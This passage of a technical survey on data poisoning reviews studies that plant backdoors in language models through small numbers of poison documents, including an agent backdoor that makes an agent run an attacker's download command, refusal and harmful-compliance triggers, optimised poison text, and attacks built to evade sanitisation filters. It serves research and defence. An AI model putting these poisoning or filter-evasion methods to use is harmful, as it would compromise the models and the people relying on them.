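A simple backdoor takes even less poison. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Models of every size learned it from 250 poison documents, though 100 were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

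In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a more dangerous behaviour but used far more poison. They pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poison. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a user's computer. The backdoor made the agent issue a command that would download and run a program of the attacker's choice.

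For each test request containing the trigger, they sampled 32 responses and counted a success if at least one included the command. The table gives the success rate and the share of individual responses that included the command. One trigger was a string that never occurs in ordinary text, and the other was ordinary text that a user's request might contain.

| Trigger | Parameters (billions) | At least one of 32 responses (%) | Single responses (%) |
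|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 4 | 92.7 | 50.9 |
| Ordinary text | 1.7 | 51.9 | 10.9 |
| Ordinary text | 0.6 | 13.1 | 0.7 |
| Rare string | 4 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| Rare string | 1.7 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Rare string | 0.6 | 2.1 | 0.1 |

So the chance that the agent misbehaved in a single response was about one in two, not 92.7%. Hu and colleagues defend the looser criterion by arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That argument is weaker for the rare string. If every request had the same 1.8% chance of producing the command, about 44% of requests would have produced it at least once in 32 tries. The actual figure was 10.5%, so the attack must have worked repeatedly on a few requests and almost never on the rest.

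A language model wrote the poison documents, and nobody optimised them against a target model, but their style still made a large difference. Documents that stated the rule linking the trigger to the command achieved the 92.7%, while sample conversations that showed an assistant following the rule achieved only 3.2%. A systematic search for better poison could therefore bring large gains.

### Number or share?

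The success of the backdoors that Souly and colleagues tested depended much more on the number of poison documents than on their share of the training data. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the same 250 documents worked on both. In another test, they resumed a model's pretraining from the halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5% gave similar success once the model had trained on the same number of poison examples. When they fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also made little difference.

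Clean text doesn't contain a rare trigger, so it gives the model no evidence against the poison. Similarly, the clean points in the two-parameter model didn't constrain $\varphi$, so one poison point could set it.

Vaccine misinformation, by contrast, probably has to outweigh the genuine information about vaccines in the clean text. According to TechSpot, Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on the largest LLaMA 2 model, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100. That many articles would keep the poisoned share of the training data at 0.001%. If only the number of articles mattered, 2,000 would be enough. The estimate assumes that the share matters, so it isn't evidence that it does.

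The agent backdoor doesn't clearly follow either rule. In extra runs with the rare string, Hu and colleagues put 50,000 poison documents into training sets of different sizes. By the one-in-32 criterion, the attack succeeded on 0.6% of requests for the smallest model (a poison share of 0.07%), 20.8% for the middle one (0.025%) and 0.8% for the largest (0.01%). Chance may explain much of this pattern, because each figure comes from a single run, and success rates in three runs of the largest model at a poison share of 0.1% ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

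In the same experiments, poisoning with 250 documents never worked. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the documents were shorter, averaging about 200 tokens compared with 1,680 for those of Souly and colleagues, and the behaviour was more complex and had to survive several further stages of training. The 0.1% share came to about 500,000 documents. That is a lot, but perhaps achievable, since Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter about 0.27% of Dolma, another pretraining dataset.

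### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clean data can even make a backdoor stronger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users to the training data, the fine-tuned copy answered in German 72% of the time when an ordinary question mentioned the name, and never when it didn't.

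The extra training steps don't explain this, because training for just as long on the poison alone still produced no German. When Clarke and colleagues fixed the dataset at 30,000 examples, the effect peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the examples were poisoned and was zero when all or none were.

They explain the result with a regression in which both the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name) can account for the German. Suppose the task has a feature value of 3 and the trigger a value of 1, with weights $a$ and $b$. Every poison example then requires

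$$3a + b = 1$$

A small penalty on squared weights selects $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.1$, so nine tenths of the effect comes from the task. An ordinary question that mentions the name contains the trigger but not the task, so the effect there is only 0.1. Adding clean examples of the same task requires $3a = 0$, so $b = 1$ and the trigger has its full effect.

The content of the clean data therefore matters as well as the amount. Clean examples of the same task gave the strongest effect, and unrelated instructions weakened it. Souly and colleagues matched every poison example in their fine-tuning data with a clean example of the same task, in which a harmful request lacked the trigger and was refused. The attack in the German experiment still needed a minimum number of poison examples, however much clean data there was.

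### Why text is hard to optimise

Poisoned text is harder to optimise than poisoned images because an attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can only replace a token with a different one. Categorical features in house-price data cause the same difficulty on a much smaller scale. A vocabulary of 49,136 tokens allows about $10^{1201}$ possible passages of 256 tokens, with no gradient to follow from one to the next.

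Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, worked around this by letting each position in the text hold a mixture of tokens. Inside the model, a list of numbers $e_v$ represents each token $v$. The mixture at position $i$ is

$$\bar e_i = \sum_v \pi_{i,v}\, e_v$$

where the weights $\pi_{i,v}$ are positive and add up to 1. The weights can change gradually, so the attacker can follow a gradient. At the end, the attacker draws real tokens according to the weights. The resulting text only approximates the mixture, so it may work less well.

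The other obstacle is the time and hardware that training requires. The strongest attack on CIFAR-10 required training a new network for every update to the poison. Hu and colleagues' largest model, which is small by current standards, took 4.5 days to pretrain on 16 graphics processors. A hundred updates at that rate would take 450 days. The attacker would also have to anticipate the later stages of training, which the developer designs in private.

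### Teaching a secret that the data don't contain

Bouaziz and colleagues avoided repeated pretraining by using gradient matching, which had worked on images. They wanted dataset owners to be able to find out whether someone had trained a model on their data. The owner chooses a secret prompt and response, both made of random tokens, and calculates the gradient this pair would produce in one trained model. The owner then optimises other passages so that their gradients point in the same direction, and adds only those passages to the dataset.

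To test this, they pretrained new models from different starting values, with less than 0.005% of the tokens poisoned. They gave each model the secret prompt and checked whether the tokens of the secret response were among its most likely predictions, up to the top 20. A clean model has about a 1 in 2,500 chance of including a given token in its top 20. With four secrets of five tokens each, the probability of a clean model matching the results of a poisoned model with 1.4 billion parameters was about $10^{-55}$.

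This is overwhelming evidence that the model trained on the poisoned data, which is all a dataset owner needs. An attacker would need more, because a token can pass the test without being the one the model would produce.

The model learned the secret better when Bouaziz and colleagues put it directly into the training data than when they used optimised passages. The advantage of optimised passages is that a search of the data for the secret would find nothing. However, they read as gibberish, and a standard text-quality filter flagged all of them. The method also assumes that the attacker knows how the learner's model divides text into tokens. It is less sensitive to the model's size. Passages computed on a larger model worked better against a small model than passages computed on a model of the same small size.

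Optimisation also isn't the only way to teach a model something that its training data don't contain. Clarke and colleagues used lists of numbers to teach a model to answer in German, without any German text. But their method relies on the poison coming from the same base model that is then fine-tuned on it, which gradient matching doesn't require.

Other attempts at optimisation have had mixed results. *Infusion* (Rosser and colleagues, 2026) used the influence formula to select and alter existing training examples. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), this method reliably changed behaviour only in image models, and its effects on language models faded with longer training. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) optimises the selection of poison examples and leaves their wording unchanged.

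### Lowering a model's general ability

All these attacks aim to leave the model's other abilities intact, and they largely do. Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean one. Bouaziz and colleagues found no significant difference either. A small amount of poison can plant a behaviour in a language model, but these results don't suggest that it can make the model worse at everything.

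Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured general damage directly, using random poison at higher rates than studies of backdoors use. Their measure was perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. On clean text, the relative increase in perplexity roughly followed

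$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoning rate, and $C$ and $a$ depend on the model's size and how long it has trained.

In a simple model, $a$ should be 2. Adding one ordinary label error to the 100 clean points of the one-slope example lowers the slope by 0.02, and adding two lowers it by 0.04, so the squared error roughly quadruples. Halder and colleagues proved that this holds generally when the training objective changes smoothly with the poisoning rate around a well-defined optimum. The exponents they measured in language models were not whole numbers, so the training must break these conditions in some way.

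Their proposed explanation is that models learn a lot from rare, extreme examples. Limiting the influence of these examples keeps out poison but also discards useful information. In a simplified regression with the best possible limit, they derived exponents of $q/(q+2)$ when the number of parameters grows in proportion to the data, and $2 - 2/q$ when data are plentiful. A smaller $q$ means that extreme examples are more common. If $q$ is 4, the exponents are 0.67 and 1.5, so cutting the poisoning rate to a hundredth would divide the damage by about 22 in the first case and by 1,000 in the second. An exponent of 2 would divide it by 10,000. Small amounts of poison could therefore do more general harm than the simple theory predicts, although Halder and colleagues present the link between this regression and real language models as a hypothesis.

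Random poison is also a poor guide to the worst case, as the attacks on image classifiers showed. Optimised text might do much more general damage to a language model, but an attacker would first have to overcome discrete tokens and expensive pretraining.

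## How should the damage be measured?

A rise in perplexity after random poisoning and the success rate of a backdoor measure different kinds of harm, and no single number covers both. Any such number means little unless we know how much training data the attacker could change and how much effort went into finding the attack.

### What each measure leaves out

Accuracy loss is the clean model's accuracy minus the poisoned model's, in percentage points, on the same clean test data. It suits indiscriminate attacks, but it counts all mistakes equally. A lender may lose the whole loan by accepting an applicant who doesn't repay, but loses only some interest by refusing one who would have. Accuracy can also fall very little when a model gets every example of a rare class wrong.

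A useless model can still have a high accuracy. At their two largest budgets, Costa and colleagues lowered the accuracy of a model that classifies universities by 18.5 points, which sounds like partial damage. But 73% of the universities belong to one class, so a model that has learned nothing can score 73% by always giving that answer. They therefore also calculated the Matthews correlation coefficient:

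$$\text{MCC} = \frac{s - uv}{\sqrt{u(1-u)\,v(1-v)}}$$

Here $u$ is the share of test records whose true answer is "yes", $v$ is the share for which the model predicts "yes", and $s$ is the share for which both are "yes". The coefficient is 1 for perfect predictions. If the predictions are unrelated to the truth, $s$ is about $uv$ and the coefficient is about 0. For the poisoned university model, it was close to 0.

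Accuracy doesn't apply to regression models, so researchers often report an error ratio, which is the poisoned model's mean squared error divided by the clean model's. The ratio depends heavily on how good the clean model was. The clean model in the one-slope example has no error, so any damage gives an infinite ratio. Squaring also makes the damage look larger, since a ratio of 4 means the typical error has only doubled.

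A backdoor's attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger that get the attacker's chosen answer. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) used a small white square as the trigger and "0" as the chosen answer. Their poisoned models gave this answer for at least 98% of the handwritten digits with the square, while accuracy on clean digits fell by at most 1.2 points. Their success rate excludes genuine zeros, which would have counted as successes without any attack.

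An attack's success rate should be compared with how often a clean model gives the same answer and how often the poisoned model gives it without the trigger. The success rate can also be too coarse to guide a search for effective poison sets. In one test in *Pick Your Poison*, which plants backdoors in language models, 82% of randomly chosen poison sets had a success rate of 0%. The success rate couldn't distinguish the sets that nearly worked from those that were far from working, but the model's loss on the attacker's chosen answer could, because it changes gradually.

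Worst-group error is the highest error in any group of people or inputs. It reveals harm that an average conceals, but only for groups that the records identify. Chance can also easily distort it. Suppose a harmless model is 90% accurate for everyone, and a tester checks 100 groups of 20 people each. There is about a 99% chance that at least one group will show accuracy of 75% or less. A tester therefore has to name the groups in advance or confirm the result on new data.

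Some studies measure changes in decisions. For warfarin, Jagielski and colleagues calculated how far each predicted dose moved from the clean model's prediction. This measure counts a change as damage even if it brings the dose closer to the true dose. Müller and colleagues avoided that problem by counting the patients whose predicted dose was within 20% of the true dose, but their measure treats a dose 21% too high the same as one 300% too high.

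Damage can also be measured by fixing the harm and finding the smallest budget that causes it. This suits a hospital or lender that knows which outcome it cannot accept. The exact budget is often too hard to compute, so *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates a lower and an upper limit. Suppose a model classifies a vehicle as a car and the attacker wants "truck". The lower limit is the fewest label flips that put the score for "truck" above the score for "car", ignoring all other classes. Any attack that makes "truck" the winner must also do this, so it needs at least as many flips. To find the upper limit, the method flips the most useful labels one at a time until "truck" wins. This is a working attack, so the smallest budget can't be higher than the number of flips it used.

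### Ways of stating a budget

A poisoning rate is the natural way to state the attacker's budget when poison has to outweigh genuine data, as in attacks on overall accuracy. For a backdoor with a rare trigger, the number of poison points is more informative. A maximum change per point matters when a person might inspect the data, but it doesn't limit how many points the attacker controls. The share of points changed also matters, because faint changes to every training image can ruin a network, while the same changes to half of them do little.

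The poisoning rate also depends on whether the attacker adds records or alters existing ones. In the lender example, all 50 self-employed borrowers had repaid, and the attacker added 50 false defaulters. An attacker who can alter existing labels needs to change only 25, because each change removes a genuine record as well as creating a false one. The poisoning rate falls from 5% to 2.6%, but the lender is equally unable to tell which records are true.

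Few studies state how much searching the attacker may do. *Pick Your Poison* measures this as the number of times the attacker can train a model on a candidate poison set and check the result. Its main searches used 500 to 3,000 such runs, at an estimated cost of $75 to $150.

### The damage ratio

The damage ratio combines accuracy loss and poisoning rate in one number:

$$\text{damage ratio} = \frac{\text{accuracy lost (percentage points)}}{\text{poisoned share of the training data (per cent)}}$$

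A ratio of 1 means that poisoning 1% of the data lowers accuracy by one percentage point. Engstrom and colleagues note that researchers had found it difficult to do even this much damage to neural networks. The table lists the ratios for their attack and several others, with random label errors for comparison.

| Attack | Model and data | Poisoning rate (%) | Accuracy lost (points) | Damage ratio |
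|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metagradient descent | Smoothed network, CIFAR-10 | 2.5 | 14.4 | 5.8 |
| Same poison | Ordinary network, CIFAR-10 | 2.5 | 10.2 | 4.1 |
| Gradient cancelling, valid images | Network, CIFAR-10 | 2.5 | Under 1 | Under 0.4 |
| Bilevel attack | Logistic regression, Spambase | 4.8 | 26.0 | 5.5 |
| Bilevel attack | Logistic regression, Banknote | 4.6 | 13.2 | 2.9 |
| Bilevel attack | Logistic regression, Biopsy | 4.7 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
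| Random wrong labels | Logistic regression, MNIST | 5.0 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Random wrong labels | Random forest, MNIST | 5.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The bilevel attacks come from Costa and colleagues, who state their budget as 5% of the clean data. Dividing by 5% instead of the poisoning rate would give ratios of 5.2, 2.6 and 0.3.

These numbers can't be used to rank the attacks. Costa and colleagues used the same method on the same type of model each time, yet the ratio for spam is about 18 times the ratio for breast cancer. The difference must come from the data, including how the fixed penalty suits each dataset. The ratios for spam and metagradient descent are almost equal, but this doesn't show that the attacks are equally strong, because neither was tested on the other's task.

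The ratio also changes with the budget. At the largest budget, the ratio for spam falls to 1.6 because the filter has little accuracy left to lose. For the glass data, doubling the smallest budget raises the ratio from 0.3 to 1.5. Altering every training image reduced one network's accuracy almost to chance, but the ratio was only 0.8. A fair comparison therefore uses the same data, model, poisoning rate and feasible set. The comparison between metagradient descent and gradient cancelling comes closest, because both attacks had to produce valid images for the same dataset at the same rate.

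Small ratios may also be mostly noise. At the smallest budget, the glass model lost an average of 1.5 points over five splits of the data, with a standard deviation of 1.9.

### A sound test

A test that avoids these problems has seven steps:

1. Train the model on clean data and record every measure that the test will use.
2. Add random errors and random label flips at the same poisoning rate.
3. Run the optimised attack, allowing only values that could occur in real data.
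4. Retrain the model from scratch on the poisoned data, with several random seeds.
5. Train a type of model that the attacker did not use to compute the poison.
6. Let the learner retune its settings on the poisoned data.
7. Give the learner a defence, and let the attacker take that defence into account.

If the attacker replaces records, the first step needs a second clean model, trained only on the genuine records that remain. Otherwise, the damage attributed to the poison will include the effect of losing genuine data.

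Comparing optimised poisoning with random errors shows how much of the damage comes from optimisation. Khan and Abusaqer trained models on 8,000 handwritten digits, some with random wrong labels. When 20% of the labels were wrong, logistic regression lost 7.1 points of accuracy and a random forest lost 0.8. But they used a single random seed and 2,000 test images, so small differences are unreliable. For example, on images of clothing, the random forest appeared to lose 0.7 points with 5% wrong labels but 0.2 points with 20%.

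An attack that tries many poison sets and keeps the best one should be compared with the best of equally many random sets. In *Pick Your Poison*, random poison sets had an average success rate of 24% over three tasks, while the best of 1,500 random sets for each task averaged 56%. An optimised attack that reached 50% after 1,500 training runs would therefore beat the average random set but do worse than random search with the same number of runs. *Pick Your Poison* chooses the best set on one group of inputs and reports its success on another, so that lucky results don't inflate the reported rate.

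Invalid inputs can make a result hard to interpret. Costa and colleagues, for example, allowed fractional medical scores. The best possible attack under this looser rule is at least as damaging as the best valid one. But the attack a search finds may be impossible in practice, so it doesn't prove that a real attacker could do the same damage.

A single training run can also make a model look more resistant to poisoning than it is. In *Pick Your Poison*, doubling the clean data seemed to defeat the backdoors, whose success rate was 0% when every training step used the whole dataset. When training used small random batches, as it usually does, the success rate on the same data reached 71% for some seeds.

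The paper also tested poison sets chosen for one language model on nine others, comparing the best of ten chosen sets with the best of ten random ones. The chosen sets did better on six of the nine models for two of the tasks, but on only four for the third. Much of the advantage of careful selection may therefore disappear when the attacker doesn't know the model. The paper did not test its poison against active defences, so its success rates apply only to undefended models.

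### When the learner retunes its settings

Most attacks assume that the learner's hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, stay the same after the data change. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, showed that this can overstate the damage. They studied the strength $\lambda$ of the penalty on large parameters. The learner has a small set of trusted data, $D_{\text{val}}$, and chooses the $\lambda$ that gives the lowest loss on it. The attacker knows this and tries to raise the same loss:

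$$\min_{\lambda}\; \max_{D_p}\; L\big(D_{\text{val}}, \hat\theta\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat\theta \in \arg\min_\theta \Big\{ L\big(D_{\text{tr}} \cup D_p, \theta\big) + \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2 \Big\}$$

They solved this approximately, using hypergradients for both sides. In each round, the poison moves a step in the direction that raises the loss on the trusted data, and $\lambda$ moves a step in the direction that lowers it.

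Retuning the penalty works against poison that makes the parameters too large, as the one-slope model shows. A penalty of $\lambda\theta^2$ adds $\lambda$ to the denominator of the slope, so one poison point at (1, 3) gives a slope of $7/(5+\lambda)$, and one at (1, −1) gives $3/(5+\lambda)$. Without a penalty, the slopes are 1.4 and 0.6. Both are 0.4 away from the clean slope of 1, so the two attacks do equal damage. A learner with a few trusted points would respond to the first attack by choosing $\lambda = 2$, which brings the slope back to 1. Against the second attack, any penalty would make the slope even smaller, so the best choice is $\lambda = 0$ and the damage remains.

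Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested logistic regression on telling apart pairs of digits, types of clothing and classes of photo. Each task had 5,000 training points and 500 or 1,000 trusted points. The attacker replaced up to 35% of the training points. The results are averages over ten splits of the data. With no penalty, or with one tuned on clean data, the error rose steeply as the poisoning rate increased. A very strong fixed penalty limited the rise but made the model less accurate on clean data, especially for photos. The retuned penalty avoided both problems. It was weak on clean data and grew with the poisoning rate until it levelled off.

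They also found that the unpenalised attack made the parameters larger, which is the case where retuning helps in the one-slope model. Penalising the squares of the parameters gave about as much protection as penalising their absolute sizes.

The benefit depends on the trusted data. Cross-validation repeatedly splits the training data into parts for training and checking, so a learner that used it to tune its settings would check its model against poisoned records. A larger trusted set isn't always better, because the attacker in these tests could see it and use it to compute more effective poison. With a larger trusted set and a retuned penalty, the error under attack was higher for digits and clothes but lower for photos.

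Costa and colleagues kept the penalty fixed in all their attacks. A spam filter that retuned its penalty on trusted emails might therefore have a damage ratio below 5.5.

### Attacks, certificates and the gap between them

An attack that works proves that the worst case is at least as bad as the damage it does. A certificate proves that no attack within the budget can do more than a stated amount. The true worst case lies somewhere between them:

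$$\text{damage from the best known attack} \;\le\; \text{worst-case damage} \;\le\; \text{certified limit}$$

The failure of a weak attack is poor evidence that a model is safe. Someone who tested a CIFAR-10 network only with gradient cancelling and valid images would have concluded that a poisoning rate of 2.5% barely harms such networks, but metagradient descent later disproved this.

The form of a certificate depends on the attacker's goal, and *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) describes certificates for three goals. For an attack meant to make training fail, the certificate puts an upper bound on the final loss. For a targeted attack, it bounds the share of inputs for which the attack can push the prediction outside a set of safe answers. If the only safe answer is the correct one, this bound gives the certified accuracy, and no attack within the budcan push the model's accuracy below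 it. Even the worst attack may leave the accuracy well above the certified figure. A certificate against backdoors must also account for the trigger in the input.

Sosnin and colleagues get both attacks and certificates from the same calculation. They give a complete training run to an optimisation solver. Every solution it finds is a working attack, and every upper bound it proves on the damage is a certificate. They tried this on 100 points arranged in two interlocking half-moons. With an hour per test, the solver found the worst possible attack for up to five flipped labels. For six or more, it still gave a valid certificate but could not prove that its attack was the worst.

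The attack and the certificate improved for different reasons. On another small dataset, tighter limits on the model's internal values improved the certificate but hardly changed the attack. A search that repeatedly swapped poisoned and clean points and retrained the model found stronger attacks quickly. In all these experiments, older certification methods gave only the trivial guarantee of at least 0% accuracy.

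The gap between the best attack found and the proved limit on any attack's damage can change how a damage ratio should be read. At their smallest budget, Costa and colleagues' best attack on the spam filter produced a total loss of 913 on clean training data, within 6% of the limit they proved, about 967. For the cancer model, the best attack reached 46, far below the proved limit of about 74. Each misclassified record adds at least $\log 2$, or 0.69, to the loss, so a loss of 74 would allow up to 106 mistakes on about 205 training records. The attacks lowered the cancer model's accuracy by only 1.4 points, but the proof doesn't rule out an attack that makes it wrong about half the time. Its low damage ratio is therefore much weaker evidence than the spam filter's high one.

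In some problems, the gap between an attack's damage and the worst possible damage is small. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2026) studies straight lines fitted to a curve that gives, for each value, the share of the data at or below it. The greedy attack adds poison one point at a time, choosing the most harmful point each time. Comparing its damage with a proved limit showed that no attack could do more than about 25% better, and that the average room for improvement was about 3%. The gap was largest for evenly spread or bell-shaped data with a lot of poison.

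Both limits have to apply to the same situation. Sosnin and colleagues' certificates hold for one set of starting values and one order of the data, so they don't guarantee a limit on the damage when the learner retrains with a different seed. A certificate for flipped labels doesn't cover an attacker who can also change the features.

### From 3% to 80% with the same number of poison points

Most tests of backdoors in language models fix the number of poison examples and choose the examples at random. *Pick Your Poison* shows how much such tests can underestimate the worst case. It fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 model to do one of three things when a prompt contained a trigger: refuse a harmless request, output a destructive command or agree to a harmful request. Within each task, the trigger, target behaviour, clean data and number of poison examples stayed fixed. Across the three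 tasks, the attack's success rate ranged from 3% to 80%, depending only on which examples were in the poison set.

Testing every set is impossible because choosing 9 examples from 900 candidates gives about $10^{21}$ combinations, and each test requires a training run. The paper's method trains a small language model on a few hundred already tested sets to predict how well a whole set will work. The method then uses this predictor to score hundreds of thousands of new sets, tests the ten or so most promising, and adds the results to the predictor's training data.

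The table compares the success rates, in per cent, of this method and others on a smaller version of the tasks, with two to five poison examples. Each method except the random average used 1,500 training runs.

| Choice of poison set | Refuse | Output a command | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, average | 4 | 39 | 28 |
| Random, best | 39 | 76 | 52 |
| Highest total influence score, best | 58 | 68 | 41 |
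| Learned predictor, best | 72 | 92 | 67 |

A developer who tested only average random sets would have put the risk of the refusal backdoor at 4%, when at least 72% was possible. Even the learned predictor gives only a lower bound. On a much smaller model, it reached 68% after about 370 training runs, while a larger search reached 74% after about 6,500.

### Why influence scores don't add up

Influence scores did no better than random search on average in this comparison. The method behind them estimates the effect of each example separately, then adds up the estimates for a set. The true success also depends on how the members of the set interact. For a set of two examples, it is

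$$\text{success} = c + a_1 + a_2 + b_{12}$$

Here $c$ is the success rate without any poison, $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the separate effects of the two examples, and $b_{12}$ is the extra effect of using them together. $b_{12}$ is negative if the two examples teach the model the same thing, and positive if each makes the other more effective. A larger set has an extra term for every pair, and further terms for larger combinations. A sum of separate scores leaves out all these extra terms, even if each score is accurate.

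The refusal task shows how large the interactions between examples can be. In the paper, building a set by repeatedly adding whichever example helped most gave a success rate of 0% with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four. The four examples that worked best individually gave only 49% together, and four copies of the single best example gave 0%.

Interactions occur even in the one-slope model. With four poison points at (1, −1), the slope is 0. The influence formula predicts that removing one of them raises the slope by 1/8, so it predicts a slope of 0.5 after removing all four, but the slope actually returns to 1. Each poison point also holds the line in place, so every removal makes the line easier to move. The formula doesn't account for this because it uses the steepness of the loss before any points are removed. Using the steepness after all four are removed gives the right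 answer, but requires a new calculation for every set of points. When an attacker adds the points instead, the formula overestimates the change.

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, found the same underestimate in real data. They removed 1,700 different groups of training points from each of five datasets, with each group containing up to a quarter of the points, and retrained a logistic regression each time. The summed scores usually had the right sign but were too small. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) likewise concludes that the combined effect of related training points is generally much larger than the sum of their separate effects.

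Yet the influence scores ranked the groups well, with correlations between predicted and actual effects of 0.89 to 0.99. Koh and colleagues showed that such good ranking isn't guaranteed in general. Their groups also differed greatly in size and make-up, whereas an attacker has to choose between sets of equal size. The attacker looks for the set with the highest predicted effect, which favours sets whose scores overestimate their effect. A wider search can therefore lead to a less effective attack. When *Pick Your Poison* enlarged the pool of candidates from 900 to 50,000 in a test on the smaller model, the highest total influence score rose, but the success rate of the chosen sets fell from 36% to 16%.

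## Which defences hold against poison designed to avoid them?

Many defences, such as those based on influence scores, assess each training point separately, although poisoned points do their damage as a group. These defences often work well against attacks that weren't designed to avoid them. A fair test lets the attacker design the poison to avoid the defence being tested.

### Keeping the points that fit

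Jagielski and colleagues designed a defence called TRIM for linear regression. It relies on poison points fitting the genuine trend badly. The learner has $N$ records and assumes that it knows how many of them, $n$, are genuine. TRIM then works as follows:

1. Pick $n$ records at random and fit the model to them.
2. Calculate the error of every record under that model.
3. Keep the $n$ records with the smallest errors and refit the model.
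4. Repeat the second and third steps until the loss stops changing.

In most tests on medical, loan and house-price data, the TRIM defence kept the mean squared error within 1% of the error of a model trained on clean data.

They also proved a limit on the damage. Let $\alpha$ be the number of poison points divided by the number of genuine ones. If TRIM finds the best possible selection of records, at least $(1-\alpha)n$ genuine records form a set $D'$ with

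$$\text{MSE}(D', \hat\theta) \;\le\; \Big(1 + \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\Big)\, L(D_{\text{tr}}, \theta_{\text{clean}})$$

Without a penalty on large parameters, the proof is short. TRIM could select exactly the genuine records, so the total error of the best selection is no higher than theirs. At least $(1-\alpha)n$ of the selected records are genuine. Dividing the same total by this smaller number raises the average by a factor of at most $1/(1-\alpha)$, the factor in the formula. If $\alpha$ is 20%, which is a poisoning rate of 16.7%, the factor is 1.25.

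The bound excludes up to $\alpha n$ genuine records, so the model's errors on them can be any size. In the lender example with 50 self-employed borrowers and 50 false ones, $\alpha n$ is 50. TRIM could therefore discard every genuine self-employed borrower, keep the false ones and still satisfy the bound. No defence could rule this out, given the limit on learning from malicious errors.

The bound also requires TRIM to find the best selection overall (the global optimum), which it doesn't always do. The table shows the slope in the one-slope example after adding poison points at (1, −1). The correct slope is 1, and TRIM is given the number of poison points.

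| Poison points | Poisoning rate (%) | Least squares | Huber regression | TRIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.8 | 0 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 25 | 20 | −0.72 | −0.92 | −0.79 |

With 25 poison points, a line fitted to a typical random selection of 100 records has a slope of −0.72. The genuine points are then 0.34 from the line and the poison points 0.28, so TRIM keeps all the poison and discards 25 genuine points. This gives a worse slope than using no defence. A line fitted to the 100 genuine points would fit them perfectly, but TRIM never reaches that selection.

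Huber regression squares small errors but counts larger ones only in proportion to their size, so beyond a threshold, here 0.1, a larger error no longer increases a point's pull on the fit. It doesn't limit leverage, so a poison point at $x = 1$ can still pull five times as hard as a genuine point at 0.2, and just over 20 poison points outweigh 100 genuine ones. Beyond that number, Huber regression does worse than least squares because it also limits the pull of the genuine points.

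The same thing happened on real house-price data. The optimised attack of Jagielski and colleagues multiplied the mean squared error of ridge regression by 60, and using Huber regression instead multiplied the error by a further 3.3. Huber regression did well in Müller and colleagues' warfarin test, but the false records in that test had ordinary features and only their doses were extreme.

SEVER, a defence by Diakonikolas and colleagues, fits the model and calculates each record's gradient, which measures how that record pulls on the model. It finds the direction in which the gradients vary most, removes the records that stand out in that direction and refits the model. Coordinated poison records often stand out because their gradients point the same way, but they are harder to separate if each gradient is no larger than a genuine record's.

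### Attacks that anticipate the filter

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, published in a journal in 2022, tested five common filters against attacks designed to pass them. The filters remove points that are

- far from the centre of their class,
- far from that centre along the line joining the two classes,
- badly fitted by a model trained on all the data,
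- far outside the few directions that explain most of the variation in the data, or
- far from their nearest neighbours.

Each filter removed 5% of each class before the learner trained a support vector machine. The poison equalled 3% of the clean data, a poisoning rate of 2.9%. For each task, the table gives the error, in per cent, under the strongest attack tested, with the filter that worked best against it.

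| Task | Before poisoning | After poisoning and filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Spam or genuine email (Enron) | 2.9 | 23.7 |
| Opinion of film reviews (IMDB) | 11.9 | 29.2 |
| Dog or fish photos | 1.3 | About 8 |
| Handwritten 1 or 7 | 0.7 | Little change |

None of the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried evaded all the defences. Even an improved version of one raised the spam filter's error to only 10% when the learner removed training points that the model fitted poorly.

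The attacker in these experiments knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. When the learner used a different loss than the attacker expected or stopped training early, removing badly fitted points greatly reduced the damage, but the other filters still failed. An attacker's uncertainty about the learner's settings therefore gives some protection, but the learner can't rely on it.

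A stronger penalty on large parameters was no substitute for a filter. When the learner filtered points by their distance from the class centres, a stronger penalty generally raised the error, because the model became less able to fit both the genuine points and the poison.

### Why poison can look normal

A filter removes unusual records, which are not always the harmful ones. Suppose a hospital estimates an average from 900 genuine measurements, and an attacker adds 100 that are all one standard deviation above the true average. About a sixth of the genuine measurements are higher still, so a filter strict enough to remove the poison would also remove many genuine records. If the poison stays, it raises the estimate by a tenth of a standard deviation, which is three times the usual sampling error.

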